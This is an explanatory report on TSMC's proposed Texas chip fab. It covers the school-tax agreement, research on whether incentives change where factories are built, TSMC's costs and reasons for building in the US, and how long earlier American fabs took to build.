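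Terafab has four phases, each with an agreement in both districts. The eight agreements list about $120 billion of proposed investment. The expected school tax saving is about 1.4% of that amount, close to TSMC's 1.6%. The Anderson-Shiro part of Terafab's second phase is nearly the same size as TSMC's project.

| | TSMC, College Station | Terafab phase 2, Anderson-Shiro |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed investment | $22.6 billion | $24 billion |
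| Construction | 2027–31 | 2029–31 |
| Operating tax without agreement | $759.3 million | $771.4 million |
| Operating tax with agreement | $405.2 million | $435.5 million |
| Saving | $354.1 million (47%) | $335.8 million (44%) |
| Minimum jobs | 35 | 10 |

The two savings differ partly because the 20-year period starts when construction begins. Terafab would take less time to build, so it would pay full tax for the last seven years of that period, compared with five for TSMC.

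The Terafab agreements also show that a company can commit to much less than it plans. They require 80 jobs in total, although SpaceX expects to employ more than 3,000 people. After finishing each phase, SpaceX will decide whether to build the next.

Grimes County also granted Terafab a tax break, in addition to its school tax savings. In the comptroller's model, the county gives up 90% of its property tax on the phase in the table for the first nine years. That would save the company another $261 million and bring its total property tax savings on that phase to $596.9 million. The school finance formula would not replace the county's lost revenue.

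If Brazos County gives TSMC a similar tax break, the full public cost could be well above $354.1 million. The county's earlier tax agreements have not always led to quick construction. WTAW's *Brazos County Economic Development Agreement Update Includes Three Technology Projects* describes three technology companies that had agreements but had yet to start building.

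## Studies of whether tax breaks decide where factories go

Texas law requires the comptroller to decide whether a company would leave without a tax break. Economists study the same question across many projects by estimating the share of companies that took an incentive and would otherwise have built elsewhere. They call this share the "but for" percentage, and say an incentive "tips" a project when it changes the company's choice. Most of their estimates are below 25%, although a study of projects that several states competed for points to a larger effect.

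### Why the share is hard to measure

Researchers can see where a company built and what it received, but not where it would have built without the offer. The company may know, but it has an incentive not to say, because a state that learns it is the favorite has little reason to be generous.

*Exit Options in Firm-Government Negotiations* (Jensen, 2017) gives the example of a BMW factory in South Carolina. The state raised its offer from $35 million to $150 million after Nebraska made a competing bid, but BMW's internal documents show that Nebraska was never a contender.

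Comparing places with and without incentives doesn't fully separate the effect of the incentives from that of the local economy. A state may offer more because its economy is struggling, or because its economy is growing and it can afford to.

### What companies paid Texas school districts

Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used the payments that companies made to school districts under Chapter 313, the program that JETI replaced, as evidence of whether tax breaks decided where the companies built. Because the state bore most of the cost of each tax break, a district bargained mainly over its share of the company's savings. Jensen reasoned that a company could refuse to pay much if it had a real alternative, but not if it had already committed to the district.

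Across 257 projects from 2002 to 2014, companies paid districts an average of 31% of their tax savings. About one in eight paid less than 10%, and one in ten paid more than 48%.

To check whether the companies making low payments were the mobile ones, Jensen used a 2007 newspaper interview with Lynn Moak, whose consulting firm had negotiated over half of the agreements for school districts. Of the 35 projects signed by then, Moak could name only four that "really needed the incentives": a Toyota truck plant, a Motiva refinery expansion, and chip factories for Samsung and Texas Instruments. All four companies had paid their districts 7% or less of their savings.

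Jensen also asked five people who knew the program well to judge which projects on the full list had depended on the tax break. The projects they considered dependent had made smaller payments too, by about 11 to 13 percentage points after adjusting for industry and date. Jensen then used the relationship between payments and these judgments to estimate the chance that each of the 257 projects had needed the tax break.

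The average chance was between 10% and 13% in the two main versions of the model, and most other versions gave less than 15%. Jensen estimated that Texas lost $4.4 billion in revenue on projects that would have come anyway.

These percentages depend on a few people's opinions. One version of the model uses only Moak's four projects. Moak's firm had also negotiated with many of the companies, so Moak may have judged some of them mobile because they bargained hard. That would make the payments look like a better guide to mobility than they are. Jensen notes that a cap on payments introduced in 2009 causes an error in the other direction, because it made some later companies look more mobile than they were.

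The written records are harder to dispute. Jensen examined 86 early applications and found 29 in which the company had announced the project, started building or considered only Texas before it had a tax break. One wind farm's application came three years after it was built. Texas had required applicants to show that the tax break was a "determining factor," but the comptroller's files sometimes contained evidence against the claim. JETI has a similar requirement, and its effectiveness depends on the comptroller's willingness to enforce it.

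Nobody can repeat Jensen's method on JETI, because the new law bans payments to school districts.

### Estimates from other programs

In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies across the United States. He concluded that typical incentives probably decide the location of between 2% and 25% of the projects that receive them.

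Bartik sorted the estimates by their likely errors. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* gives the median for each group:

| Group of estimates | Median share of projects tipped |
|---|---|
| Probably too high | 23.5% |
| Probably too low | 0% |
| No obvious bias | 3.4% |
| All 34 | 12.7% |

The policy conclusion depends on which median is used. Bartik calculates that the average incentive package costs more than it is worth if it decides the location of 3.4% of projects, but has a small net benefit if it decides 12.7%.

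The overall median is close to Jensen's result for Texas, but most of the 34 estimates come from the group that is probably too high, which pulls the median up. The Show-Me Institute, a Missouri think tank critical of local subsidies, quotes Bartik's warning that the research was "not as rigorous as one might hope."

### A study that finds larger effects

In *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery (2025) studied large deals that states had competed to win. An earlier version (Slattery, 2022) describes a sample of 387 deals from 2002 to 2017, each worth more than $5 million to the company and each with a known runner-up. The average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years.

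Slattery treated each contest as an auction in which states raise their offers until only one remains. The company chooses the site where its profit plus the incentive is highest, so the winning state has to offer just enough to match the runner-up:

winning offer = (profit at the runner-up site − profit at the winning site) + runner-up's offer

If TSMC expected to earn $100 million more in Arizona before any incentives, and Arizona offered $50 million, Texas would have to offer at least $150 million. With hundreds of real deals, Slattery could work backward from the offers to estimate how much companies valued different features of a site.

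*Bidding for Firms*, Slattery's summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights, estimates that about half of the companies would choose a different location if every state stopped offering incentives. The earlier version put the figure at up to 44%, with 27% of companies moving to the runner-up.

Slattery's result is higher than Bartik's partly because it comes from a sample that excludes projects only one place was trying to win. *Government Incentives and Firm Location Choices* (Kim, 2020) also modeled state competition as an auction but found that companies responded much less. Slattery attributes most of the difference to Kim's sample, which includes smaller and more routine deals. Evan Mast's 2020 study of New York counties found that ending tax breaks would cause very few businesses to move, but it covered smaller firms that were less free to relocate.

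Slattery's "about half" describes what would happen if all states stopped offering incentives at the same time, so it can't simply replace Jensen's 10% to 13%. Texas can withdraw only its own offer, and Arizona's incentives would remain. In Slattery's model, a state that withdrew its offers alone would lose every company it had paid to attract, because each winning offer was only just large enough. The model therefore assumes that companies needed the money they got, so it can't be used to estimate how often they would have come without it.

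The assumption also fits JETI poorly. The law sets the discount at 50% regardless of what Arizona offers, so the saving could be far more than TSMC needs to choose Texas, or too little to persuade it. County tax breaks and state grants leave more room for bargaining.

### The case for the tax break

Supporters of these programs point to Texas's high property taxes. Texas also taxes business equipment, which several states exempt, and equipment accounts for 62% of TSMC's planned investment. The legislature created the Chapter 313 tax break in 2001 after Intel and Boeing chose places with lower property taxes. TTARA, the business group that defended Chapter 313, argues that the tax break makes up for a disadvantage that Texas created.

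Supporters also point out that a company that goes elsewhere pays Texas nothing, so even half the tax from a factory that would otherwise have gone to Arizona is a gain. Jensen accepts this reasoning for projects that would not have come to Texas without a tax break, but thinks there are few. He also acknowledges that his study did not measure whether a large factory attracts other businesses.

Slattery's results complicate the argument about high taxes. If all states gave up incentives, Texas would keep all the companies it had won or gain more than it lost, which suggests that its other attractions outweigh its taxes. TTARA could fairly answer that other states still offer incentives.

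JETI's supporters can also argue that Jensen studied a looser program, Chapter 313. Wind farms made up over 48% of the Chapter 313 projects. JETI excludes them and has stricter rules on jobs and evidence, which should remove some projects that would have come anyway. But JETI also offers a smaller discount than most large projects received under Chapter 313, so it may change the location of fewer of the remaining projects.

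Recent growth in the Texas chip industry doesn't settle the dispute. *Texas’ microchip industry investment luring high-profile firms* (Cobler, 2026) reports that a separate state fund has given $512.3 million to 29 chip projects with a combined investment of $9.3 billion. The director of Texas A&M's Semiconductor Institute, which also receives state money, credited the incentives with much of the industry's renewal. But federal support and demand from data centers grew at the same time, and the $9.3 billion includes any money companies would have invested without a grant.

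### The cost of each additional factory

A tax break that rarely changes decisions is expensive even when each agreement looks affordable, because the state also pays for the projects it would have won anyway. The cost per tipped project is the saving divided by the chance that it changes the decision:

cost per tipped project = $354.1 million ÷ chance of tipping

If Texas signed ten agreements like TSMC's and all ten factories were built, but the tax break decided the location of only one, the companies would save a total of $3.54 billion and Texas would gain one factory it would not otherwise have had.

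This measure helps compare incentives, but it overstates the loss to the treasury. Texas would never have collected the full tax from the tipped factory, so that factory's discount costs the state nothing. The last column below corrects for this by taking the $405.2 million that each tipped factory would pay over 20 years and subtracting the tax lost on factories that would have come anyway.

| Chance of tipping | Cost per tipped project | Cost per added job | Average change in school operating tax, per agreement |
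|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $1.7 million | −$278 million |
| 25% | $1.4 billion | $675,000 | −$164 million |
| 50% | $708 million | $337,000 | +$26 million |
| 75% | $472 million | $225,000 | +$215 million |

The agreement breaks even only if the chance that TSMC would come anyway is below about 53%, so the chance that the tax break decides its choice must be above about 47%. That is well above Bartik's range and Jensen's average. Slattery's figure is close to 47%, but it is for a nationwide ban, so it isn't directly comparable.

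Any wider economic benefits would have to come from relatively few jobs for the size of the tax break. TSMC would save about $169,000 per promised job, not counting any county incentives, compared with about $107,000 in Slattery's sample.

### How well the results fit a $22.6 billion fab

Jensen's average is probably too low for TSMC. Wind farms need wind and transmission lines, and the refineries and chemical plants in the sample often needed to be on the Gulf Coast. A chip company can choose more freely among states. Two of the four projects on Moak's list were chip factories, and Jensen thought large manufacturers such as Samsung were more likely than other applicants to have needed the tax break.

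Bartik's range describes incentives of typical size, and it is unclear whether TSMC's counts as typical. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows regional technology policy, Bartik calculated that Wisconsin's offer to the electronics manufacturer Foxconn was worth 30% of its wages for 20 years, more than ten times the average incentive. By the same rough measure, TSMC's saving is about 6% of wages, or around twice the average.

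At 1.6% of investment, however, TSMC's saving is small even for JETI. *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology, and Innovation (JETI)* (2026), from the Texas Governor's Office, lists savings of 3.7% for a jet fuel plant, 2.6% for a steel mill and 2.0% for an aircraft parts factory. Because a fab spends so much more on machines than on staff, the share of investment is probably the better guide to how much the saving matters to the company.

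The tax break can decide where the fab goes only if the two sites are otherwise nearly equal. Its discounted value is roughly $190 million, equivalent to about a 1% difference in the cost of building and equipping the fab.

Such a close contest is less likely when there is only one serious rival. A company choosing among many similar sites will often find two that are nearly equal, and a modest incentive can then decide between them. Brazos County and Phoenix are very different. Texas offers a large new site, while Phoenix has TSMC's existing staff and a growing group of suppliers. Chen (2026), in *Arizona lures chip boom with three key advantages*, describes suppliers moving there faster as TSMC expands. Slattery found that high-tech manufacturers value being near others in their industry, which also favors Phoenix.

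The chance that the tax break would decide whether TSMC builds in Texas could reasonably be higher than the Chapter 313 average, but the studies don't support the near-certainty implied by the comptroller's finding. To believe that the agreement would pay for itself in school operating tax, one has to believe there is about a 50% chance that the tax break would decide TSMC's choice.

The chance that tax breaks decide the location would probably be lower for any later fabs on the same land. The chemical company BASF gave a Texas district 2% of its tax savings on its first Chapter 313 project there, but 27% on an expansion seven years later. Jensen interprets the increase as a sign that BASF's threat to build elsewhere had become less convincing. TSMC would be in a similar position once it had a working fab, trained staff and suppliers in Brazos County.

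Companies also have reason to ask for tax breaks long before they decide to build. *Four-Part Harmony* (2022), an article in the trade magazine Site Selection, reported that Texas school boards received more than 400 applications in the first five months of 2022, when Chapter 313 was about to expire. That was over twice the usual number for a full year. Samsung applied for tax breaks on 11 possible chip factories during the rush, Texas Standard reported. Jensen told Site Selection that a company could secure the incentive and cancel if Texas later offered something better. JETI is due to expire at the end of 2033, so TSMC could have the same reason to apply early for fabs it may never build.

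## TSMC's costs and reasons for building in the United States

TSMC could easily afford the Texas complex. It plans $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026, nearly three times what it proposes to spend in Brazos County over about five years. Its executives discuss that spending on quarterly calls with investment analysts, which are the best public record of why TSMC builds in the United States, although they contain little about Texas.

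### Capital spending

TSMC began 2026 with a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it in July. Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said 70% to 80% of the money would go to advanced processes. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said the budget rose because customers wanted more capacity and tools had become more expensive.

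Huang gave no figure for later years but said spending from 2026 to 2028 would be far higher than in the previous three years. Outside forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs predicting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that includes a translated transcript of the October call.

The Texas project would cost an average of about $4.5 billion a year over five years, or 7% of TSMC's 2026 budget, but the spending would be uneven. If TSMC bought all $14 billion of tools in 2030, that purchase would equal more than a fifth of the 2026 budget.

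TSMC's operations brought in about $29 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole project would cost. Engineers and machines are harder for TSMC to get than money. It has nearly 20 factories under construction, and Huang described the supply of equipment as tight. Rising tool prices could make the Texas estimate too low. If the estimate uses 2026 prices and tool prices rise 5% a year, the $14 billion for tools would grow to about $17 billion by 2030.

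### What TSMC says about demand

Wei said in October that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply," Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and data center processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

Wei cited demand from American customers and help from the US government as reasons for looking beyond Arizona, according to Newtalk's report on the October call, *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (黃, 2026).

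TSMC's executives speak to several audiences on these calls. Investors want to know that expensive fabs will be full, customers may commit earlier if they expect a shortage, and the US government wants investment it can announce. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in TSMC's supply chain heard the October call as the company asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

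Even so, the calls are good evidence of what TSMC has earned and spent, because it has to report those figures to shareholders. The annual budget is also fairly strong evidence, since analysts can compare it with actual spending within months. Forecasts of demand are weaker evidence. Wei is cautious about customers' own forecasts, and told analysts in July that he believed each customer but that "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC now sends its own teams to check whether American data centers are being built on schedule and have power.

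Wei also said in July that he expected strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip along the way. The Texas fab would open in 2031, after the period his forecast covers.

Multi-year pledges are weaker evidence than the annual budget. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants. He said there was no firm schedule for spending it because the timing depended on the market and on customers.

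### How overseas fabs affect profit

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product:

gross margin = (revenue − production cost) ÷ revenue

Production cost includes wages, materials, electricity and depreciation, the yearly charge for the falling value of buildings and machines. It leaves out research, administration and income tax.

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Huang said in October that overseas fabs would lower the margin by nearly 2 percentage points for the full year, and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American fabs start up. The table applies those estimates to $100 of company-wide revenue, assuming nothing else changes.

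| | Production cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the overseas effect | about $31.60 | about $68.40 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $33.60 | $66.40 |
| With a 3-to-4-point effect | $34.60–$35.60 | $64.40–$65.40 |

On 2026 revenue of roughly $176 billion, losing 2 points of margin would cost TSMC about $3.5 billion a year, and losing 3 to 4 points would cost $5.3 billion to $7 billion. TSMC can absorb this while its prices and volumes are high. Its margin was 59.5% a year earlier, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), and it rose by almost 7 points even as production abroad grew.

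Huang's forecasts of the overseas effect may be slightly high, since a finance chief has good reason to overestimate it rather than underestimate it. In July he was still forecasting 2 to 3 points for the early years, and in 2025 TSMC lowered its estimate for that year to between 1 and 2 points, according to Quartr's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

The 2-point effect doesn't mean that an American chip costs 2% more to make. It is an average over all of TSMC's output, most of which comes from Taiwan:

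effect on company margin = overseas share of revenue × (margin in Taiwan − margin overseas)

If overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue, for example, a 2-point reduction in TSMC's overall margin would mean that their margin was 20 points lower than Taiwan's. But part of that gap would be temporary, because a new fab has a full staff and rapidly depreciating equipment before it reaches full output. Starting a new process has a similar effect wherever it happens. Huang expected the launch of 2-nanometer production in Taiwan to lower the overall margin by 3 to 4 points in late 2026, more than all the overseas fabs combined.

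### Why an American fab costs more

Published comparisons range from under 10% to several times the Taiwanese cost, mainly because they measure different things.

The largest figure is for construction. Huang told analysts in January 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He blamed labor, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to build in a new place.

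In 2020, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives. The trade group was seeking federal subsidies at the time, so it had an interest in showing a large gap that subsidies could close.

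In 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated that TSMC's cost to process a wafer was less than 10% higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said the same year that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5% and 20% more. Su's figure is what AMD would pay, which depends on TSMC's pricing as well as its costs.

The Texas budget helps explain why wafers cost only a little more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, even though construction costs much more. If the $8.6 billion of buildings would cost a quarter to a fifth as much in Taiwan, and the $14 billion of tools would cost the same because the same few companies sell them worldwide, the whole project would cost about $16 billion there. Building it in Texas would therefore cost roughly 40% more.

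The yearly charge for depreciation would differ much less. If TSMC spread the cost of the buildings over 20 years and the tools over five:

Texas: ($8.6 billion ÷ 20) + ($14 billion ÷ 5) = $3.23 billion a year

Taiwan: (about $2 billion ÷ 20) + ($14 billion ÷ 5) = $2.9 billion a year

The Texas figure is about 11% higher, close to the estimates for wafers. The calculation excludes the return TSMC's shareholders expect on the extra $6.6 billion, roughly, which is one reason an investment committee would see a larger disadvantage than an accountant.

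TechInsights put labor at under 2% of the cost of a wafer, so suppliers and scale probably explain more of the gap than wages do. In Taiwan, TSMC runs clusters of large fabs close to the companies that provide its chemicals, spare parts and repairs. A lone fab has to pay for its own warehouses and specialists, and for long deliveries of materials bought in small amounts. TSMC could reduce these costs by building more fabs in one place, and Huang said in October that it would use its growing scale in Arizona to do so. In Texas, TSMC would have to build up that scale again.

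### Tariffs and the trade agreement

A tariff can outweigh these costs because it applies to the price of a chip, and production costs are only about a third of what TSMC charges. If a chip costs $34 to make in Taiwan and sells for $100, making it in the United States for 30% more would add about $10, while a 25% tariff on the Taiwanese chip would add $25.

President Trump imposed a tariff at that rate in January 2026, but it covers only a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempts those used in American data centers. The exemption removes most of the pressure on TSMC's most important customers. Importers pay the tariff, so it affects TSMC only if customers buy less, demand lower prices or ask for American production. The threat of wider tariffs may have more influence. As of late November, Washington was still using chip tariffs to press foreign companies to produce in the United States,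 according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean site inews24.

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade agreement in January 2026. Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States set its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and offered to let chipmakers import a limited quantity without paying the special chip tariffs.

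While a company is building new American fabs, it can import up to 2.5 times their planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once a fab is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5. A fab planned for 20,000 wafers a month would therefore let TSMC import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterward. This gives TSMC a reason to keep starting new American fabs, though one in Phoenix would earn the same allowance as one in Texas.

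Federal grants give Phoenix a slight advantage, because TSMC already has one there. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing grants, and the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its first three Arizona fabs. Some of the help TSMC receives may not be public. Wei told analysts in July that the company had US government support too, "although we don't announce it."

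### The federal investment tax credit

The CHIPS Act also created the Section 48D tax credit for building and equipping chip factories, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% in 2025. The credit would be worth $7.9 billion if the whole $22.6 billion qualified, but land and offices don't. It would be worth $4.9 billion on the tools alone, almost 14 times the estimated saving from the Texas school-tax reduction.

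Under current law, a project must start construction by December 31, 2026, to qualify. TSMC plans to start building in Texas in 2027, so that project would not qualify.

TSMC could try to start early. Treasury rules let a company meet the deadline by doing significant physical work or by incurring at least 5% of the project's cost, about $1.1 billion here. But doing either in December would undercut TSMC's statement that it has not decided to build. Anything it built before signing the state agreement would also not qualify for the school-tax reduction.

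Congress may extend the deadline. On November 19, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to extend it by five years, 박 reports. In August, the Senate Finance Committee's leaders from both parties had said they wanted an extension. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again, though Congress could still make an extension retroactive.

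Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, wants the CHIPS Act tax credit to last until 2032. He argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States while the credit makes the investment affordable, so neither can replace the other. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the credit as a subsidy for data centers and the AI buildout and argues that it should expire on schedule. TSMC's gross margin of 66% lends Michel some support, since the company could pay for many American fabs itself. But TSMC can also build in Taiwan or Japan, and it will compare the return on each site as well as consider whether it can afford to build there.

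The deadline could also affect the choice between Texas and Arizona. If TSMC has properly begun another Phoenix fab by the end of 2026, that fab could earn the full credit, while one begun in Texas a few months later would get nothing. A vote by Congress to extend the credit would make the two states equal again in this respect, and could be worth far more to TSMC than the school board's vote.

### Texas or a larger Phoenix

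Many of the reasons for TSMC's expansion in the United States don't explain why it would choose Texas. The table separates the reasons TSMC has given from those others have offered or inferred.

| Reason | Who gives it | Site it favors |
|---|---|---|
| American customers want more capacity | TSMC | Either |
| US government support | TSMC | Either |
| Room for long-term growth | TSMC | Probably Texas |
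| Existing staff, suppliers and infrastructure | TSMC | Phoenix |
| Texas A&M University | Local officials | Texas |
| Political pressure and tariffs | Outside observers | Either |
| Less dependence on a single American site | Inferred | Texas |

Land is the clearest advantage of the Texas site, but TSMC still has options in Arizona. Tuan and Gorin report in *TSMC Sees Strong 2026 on AI Demand, Plans More Overseas Spending* that Wei pointed in January to a second land purchase there as a sign that more fabs would follow. Texas would become more attractive if TSMC expected to fill that land too, or if the next plot near Phoenix proved expensive or hard to supply with power and water.

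A second American campus would also protect TSMC against a local disaster. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin and disrupted production there for weeks. Fabs in two states are unlikely to suffer the same storm, grid failure or water shortage. But Texas would add little protection against a war or blockade around Taiwan, because TSMC's Phoenix campus is already just as far away.

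StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary of the January call, lists Taiwan's electricity supply as TSMC management's first worry about power. That is a reason to build abroad, and Texas has a record of adding generation quickly. But the state's chip industry will need better infrastructure to keep growing, according to Crane (2026) in *Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

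Phoenix has the advantage in workers and suppliers. Texas A&M has one of the country's largest engineering colleges, and TSMC could recruit students, sponsor research and share training equipment a few miles from the fab. But graduates can move to Arizona, while most of the experienced technicians TSMC needs to start a fab already live near existing ones. In Texas, TSMC would also compete with Samsung and Terafab for staff.

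Terafab could also help TSMC by giving it a customer and a ready-made building. But Wei says TSMC must run any fab it takes part in, while Musk has written that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC might at most sublease part of it, Chan reports. Pursuing a separate site in Brazos County strengthens TSMC's position in its talks with Musk, whether or not it intends to build there. A Terafab deal could replace the Brazos County project by giving TSMC the Texas capacity it wants without a new campus.

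On cost alone, TSMC would probably do better to keep expanding in Phoenix until it runs short of land, power or workers there. Texas makes more sense if the company expects American demand to exceed what Phoenix can supply in the 2030s, since preparing another site would take years. To prepare, TSMC could buy the land and secure the tax agreement now, and order the tools later.

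## How long earlier US chip factories took

TSMC plans to start building in Texas in 2027 and begin commercial operation in 2031. Its first Phoenix fab took about three and a half years from construction to volume production, and its second will take about four and three-quarters on its current schedule. The four-year plan for Texas is therefore realistic, though a one-year delay would not be unusual. Samsung's and Intel's new American fabs have fallen much further behind, largely because the companies chose to slow the projects.

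### The steps in building a fab

The ranges below are rough and apply to a large, advanced fab in the United States. Builders overlap the steps, so the whole project takes less time than the steps added together.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Permits and site work | 6–18 months |
| Building shell | 12–18 months |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 6–12 months |
| Tool installation | 9–15 months |
| Qualification | 6–12 months |
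| Growth from first volume production to full output | a year or more |

A chip factory needs permits for air pollution and wastewater because it uses solvents, acids and etching gases. Crews also have to level the land and lay foundations heavy enough to damp vibration. In January 2026, TSMC told investors it had just bought a second large piece of land in Phoenix, according to a transcript excerpt from SemiWiki, a site that covers the chip industry. TSMC started work on its new South Campus there in December, about 11 months later.

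A chip factory's shell is its frame, walls and roof. TSMC was already building its second Phoenix factory in December 2022 and placed the last steel beam in February 2024, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Arizona and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Up To $6.6 Billion* (2024). TSMC finished the building about 14 months later.

Inside the shell, workers build the cleanroom, where fans push filtered air down through a perforated floor to carry dust away from the wafers. Pumps, pipes and electrical equipment fill the levels below. Installers then connect each tool to power, very pure water, gases, chemicals and exhaust, and the toolmaker's engineers calibrate it.

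Qualification means proving that the line makes good chips reliably. Engineers send test wafers through the whole process, look for faults, adjust the machines and try again. Each round can take about three months, so three rounds can take most of a year. Customers also test finished chips, often by running them at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

A customer has to validate a chip at a new factory even if TSMC already makes that chip elsewhere. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), AMD says it has validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix and plans to make the next generation there on the 2-nanometer process.

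Many American fabs were built faster than these ranges suggest. In a 2021 study, John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that new American fabs in the 2010s took an average of about two and a half years from the start of construction to production, compared with less than two in Taiwan. But many of those American fabs used simpler processes that required fewer steps and tools than the one TSMC plans for Texas.

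Tool installation caused the best-known delay in Phoenix. In July 2023 TSMC said it didn't have enough workers skilled enough to install equipment in an advanced fab, and it postponed the first fab's production from 2024 to 2025. Elsewhere, the longest delays have come just before this step, when a company has a building but decides not to install the tools yet. Waiting then costs relatively little because the company hasn't paid for most of them.

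### The Phoenix timeline

In May 2020, TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024 (TSMC, 2020). It announced a second fab in December 2022, at a ceremony for the arrival of the first tools (TSMC, 2022). The table shows the production dates for each fab.

| Fab | First target | Later forecasts | Result or current target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2024 | 2025, then the first half of 2025 | Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024 |
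| Second | 2026 | 2027 or 2028, then 2028, then the second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | End of the decade | No change | End of the decade |
| Fourth | None | None | None |
| Fifth | None | None | None |

The first fab began volume production just within the year TSMC originally named, despite its reputation for being late. It used N4, a refined version of the 5-nanometer process TSMC had planned to use. TSMC (2025) told customers that the share of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan.

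The second fab is more clearly delayed and will miss its original target by about a year. TSMC postponed it in January 2024, while still negotiating its federal grant. On its web page about the grant, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 2028 as the expected start of production.

TSMC then made up some of the lost time. It finished building the second factory ahead of schedule, according to ABC15 Arizona's *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule*. In January 2026 it brought production forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The target is now the third quarter of that year, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

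A finished building is also a poor guide to when a fab will start producing chips. TSMC completed the second fab's structure in the spring of 2025 and planned to install tools during 2026, but it expects volume production to start more than two years after the structure was finished.

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *TSMC denies media reports on US expansion impacting global projects*. It was applying for permits for the fourth in January 2026. It held a groundbreaking for the fifth on December 4 but did not give a production date.

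The December ceremony was 27 days before the construction deadline for the federal tax credit, so TSMC had a strong financial reason to start real work on the fifth fab before the end of the year.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown about 22-fold since 2020, while one fab has reached volume production.

| Announcement | Planned total | What TSMC planned to build |
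|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 12 fabs and packaging plants, and a research center |

Most of the increase pays for additional factories, so it doesn't mean the original fab went 22 times over budget. The cost per factory has also risen, partly because the later ones are larger and use newer processes. The latest $100 billion would pay for four facilities, averaging $25 billion each. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a 2-nanometer fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. The Texas project, at $22.6 billion, is below that range, which could mean TSMC plans a smaller fab there or its estimate is low.

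These totals are plans and give little idea of how much TSMC has spent. The 2020 announcement spread $12 billion over 2021 to 2029. TSMC (2025) raised the total to $165 billion that March without giving an end date for the spending. The latest $100 billion has no firm schedule either.

Taiwan's economics ministry has approved $44 billion, about 17% of the planned total. That is a firmer number, but it doesn't show how much TSMC has spent, because the company can get approval to send money abroad before it pays a builder or toolmaker.

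#### The December 4 announcement

At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, Wei announced that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters the same day that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July and that its "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion" (Reuters report carried by KSEV Radio, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

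Some early reports treated the $100 billion as new money. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026), a Fox Business article, added it to the earlier total and gave a potential total of $365 billion. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) also added it to the earlier total.

Some of the confusion was visible on stage. 黃 (2026) reports in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, for yam News, that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, twice said $265 billion before Trump leaned over and whispered "365" in his ear. Wei had joked earlier that he had to add another $100 billion every time he saw the president.

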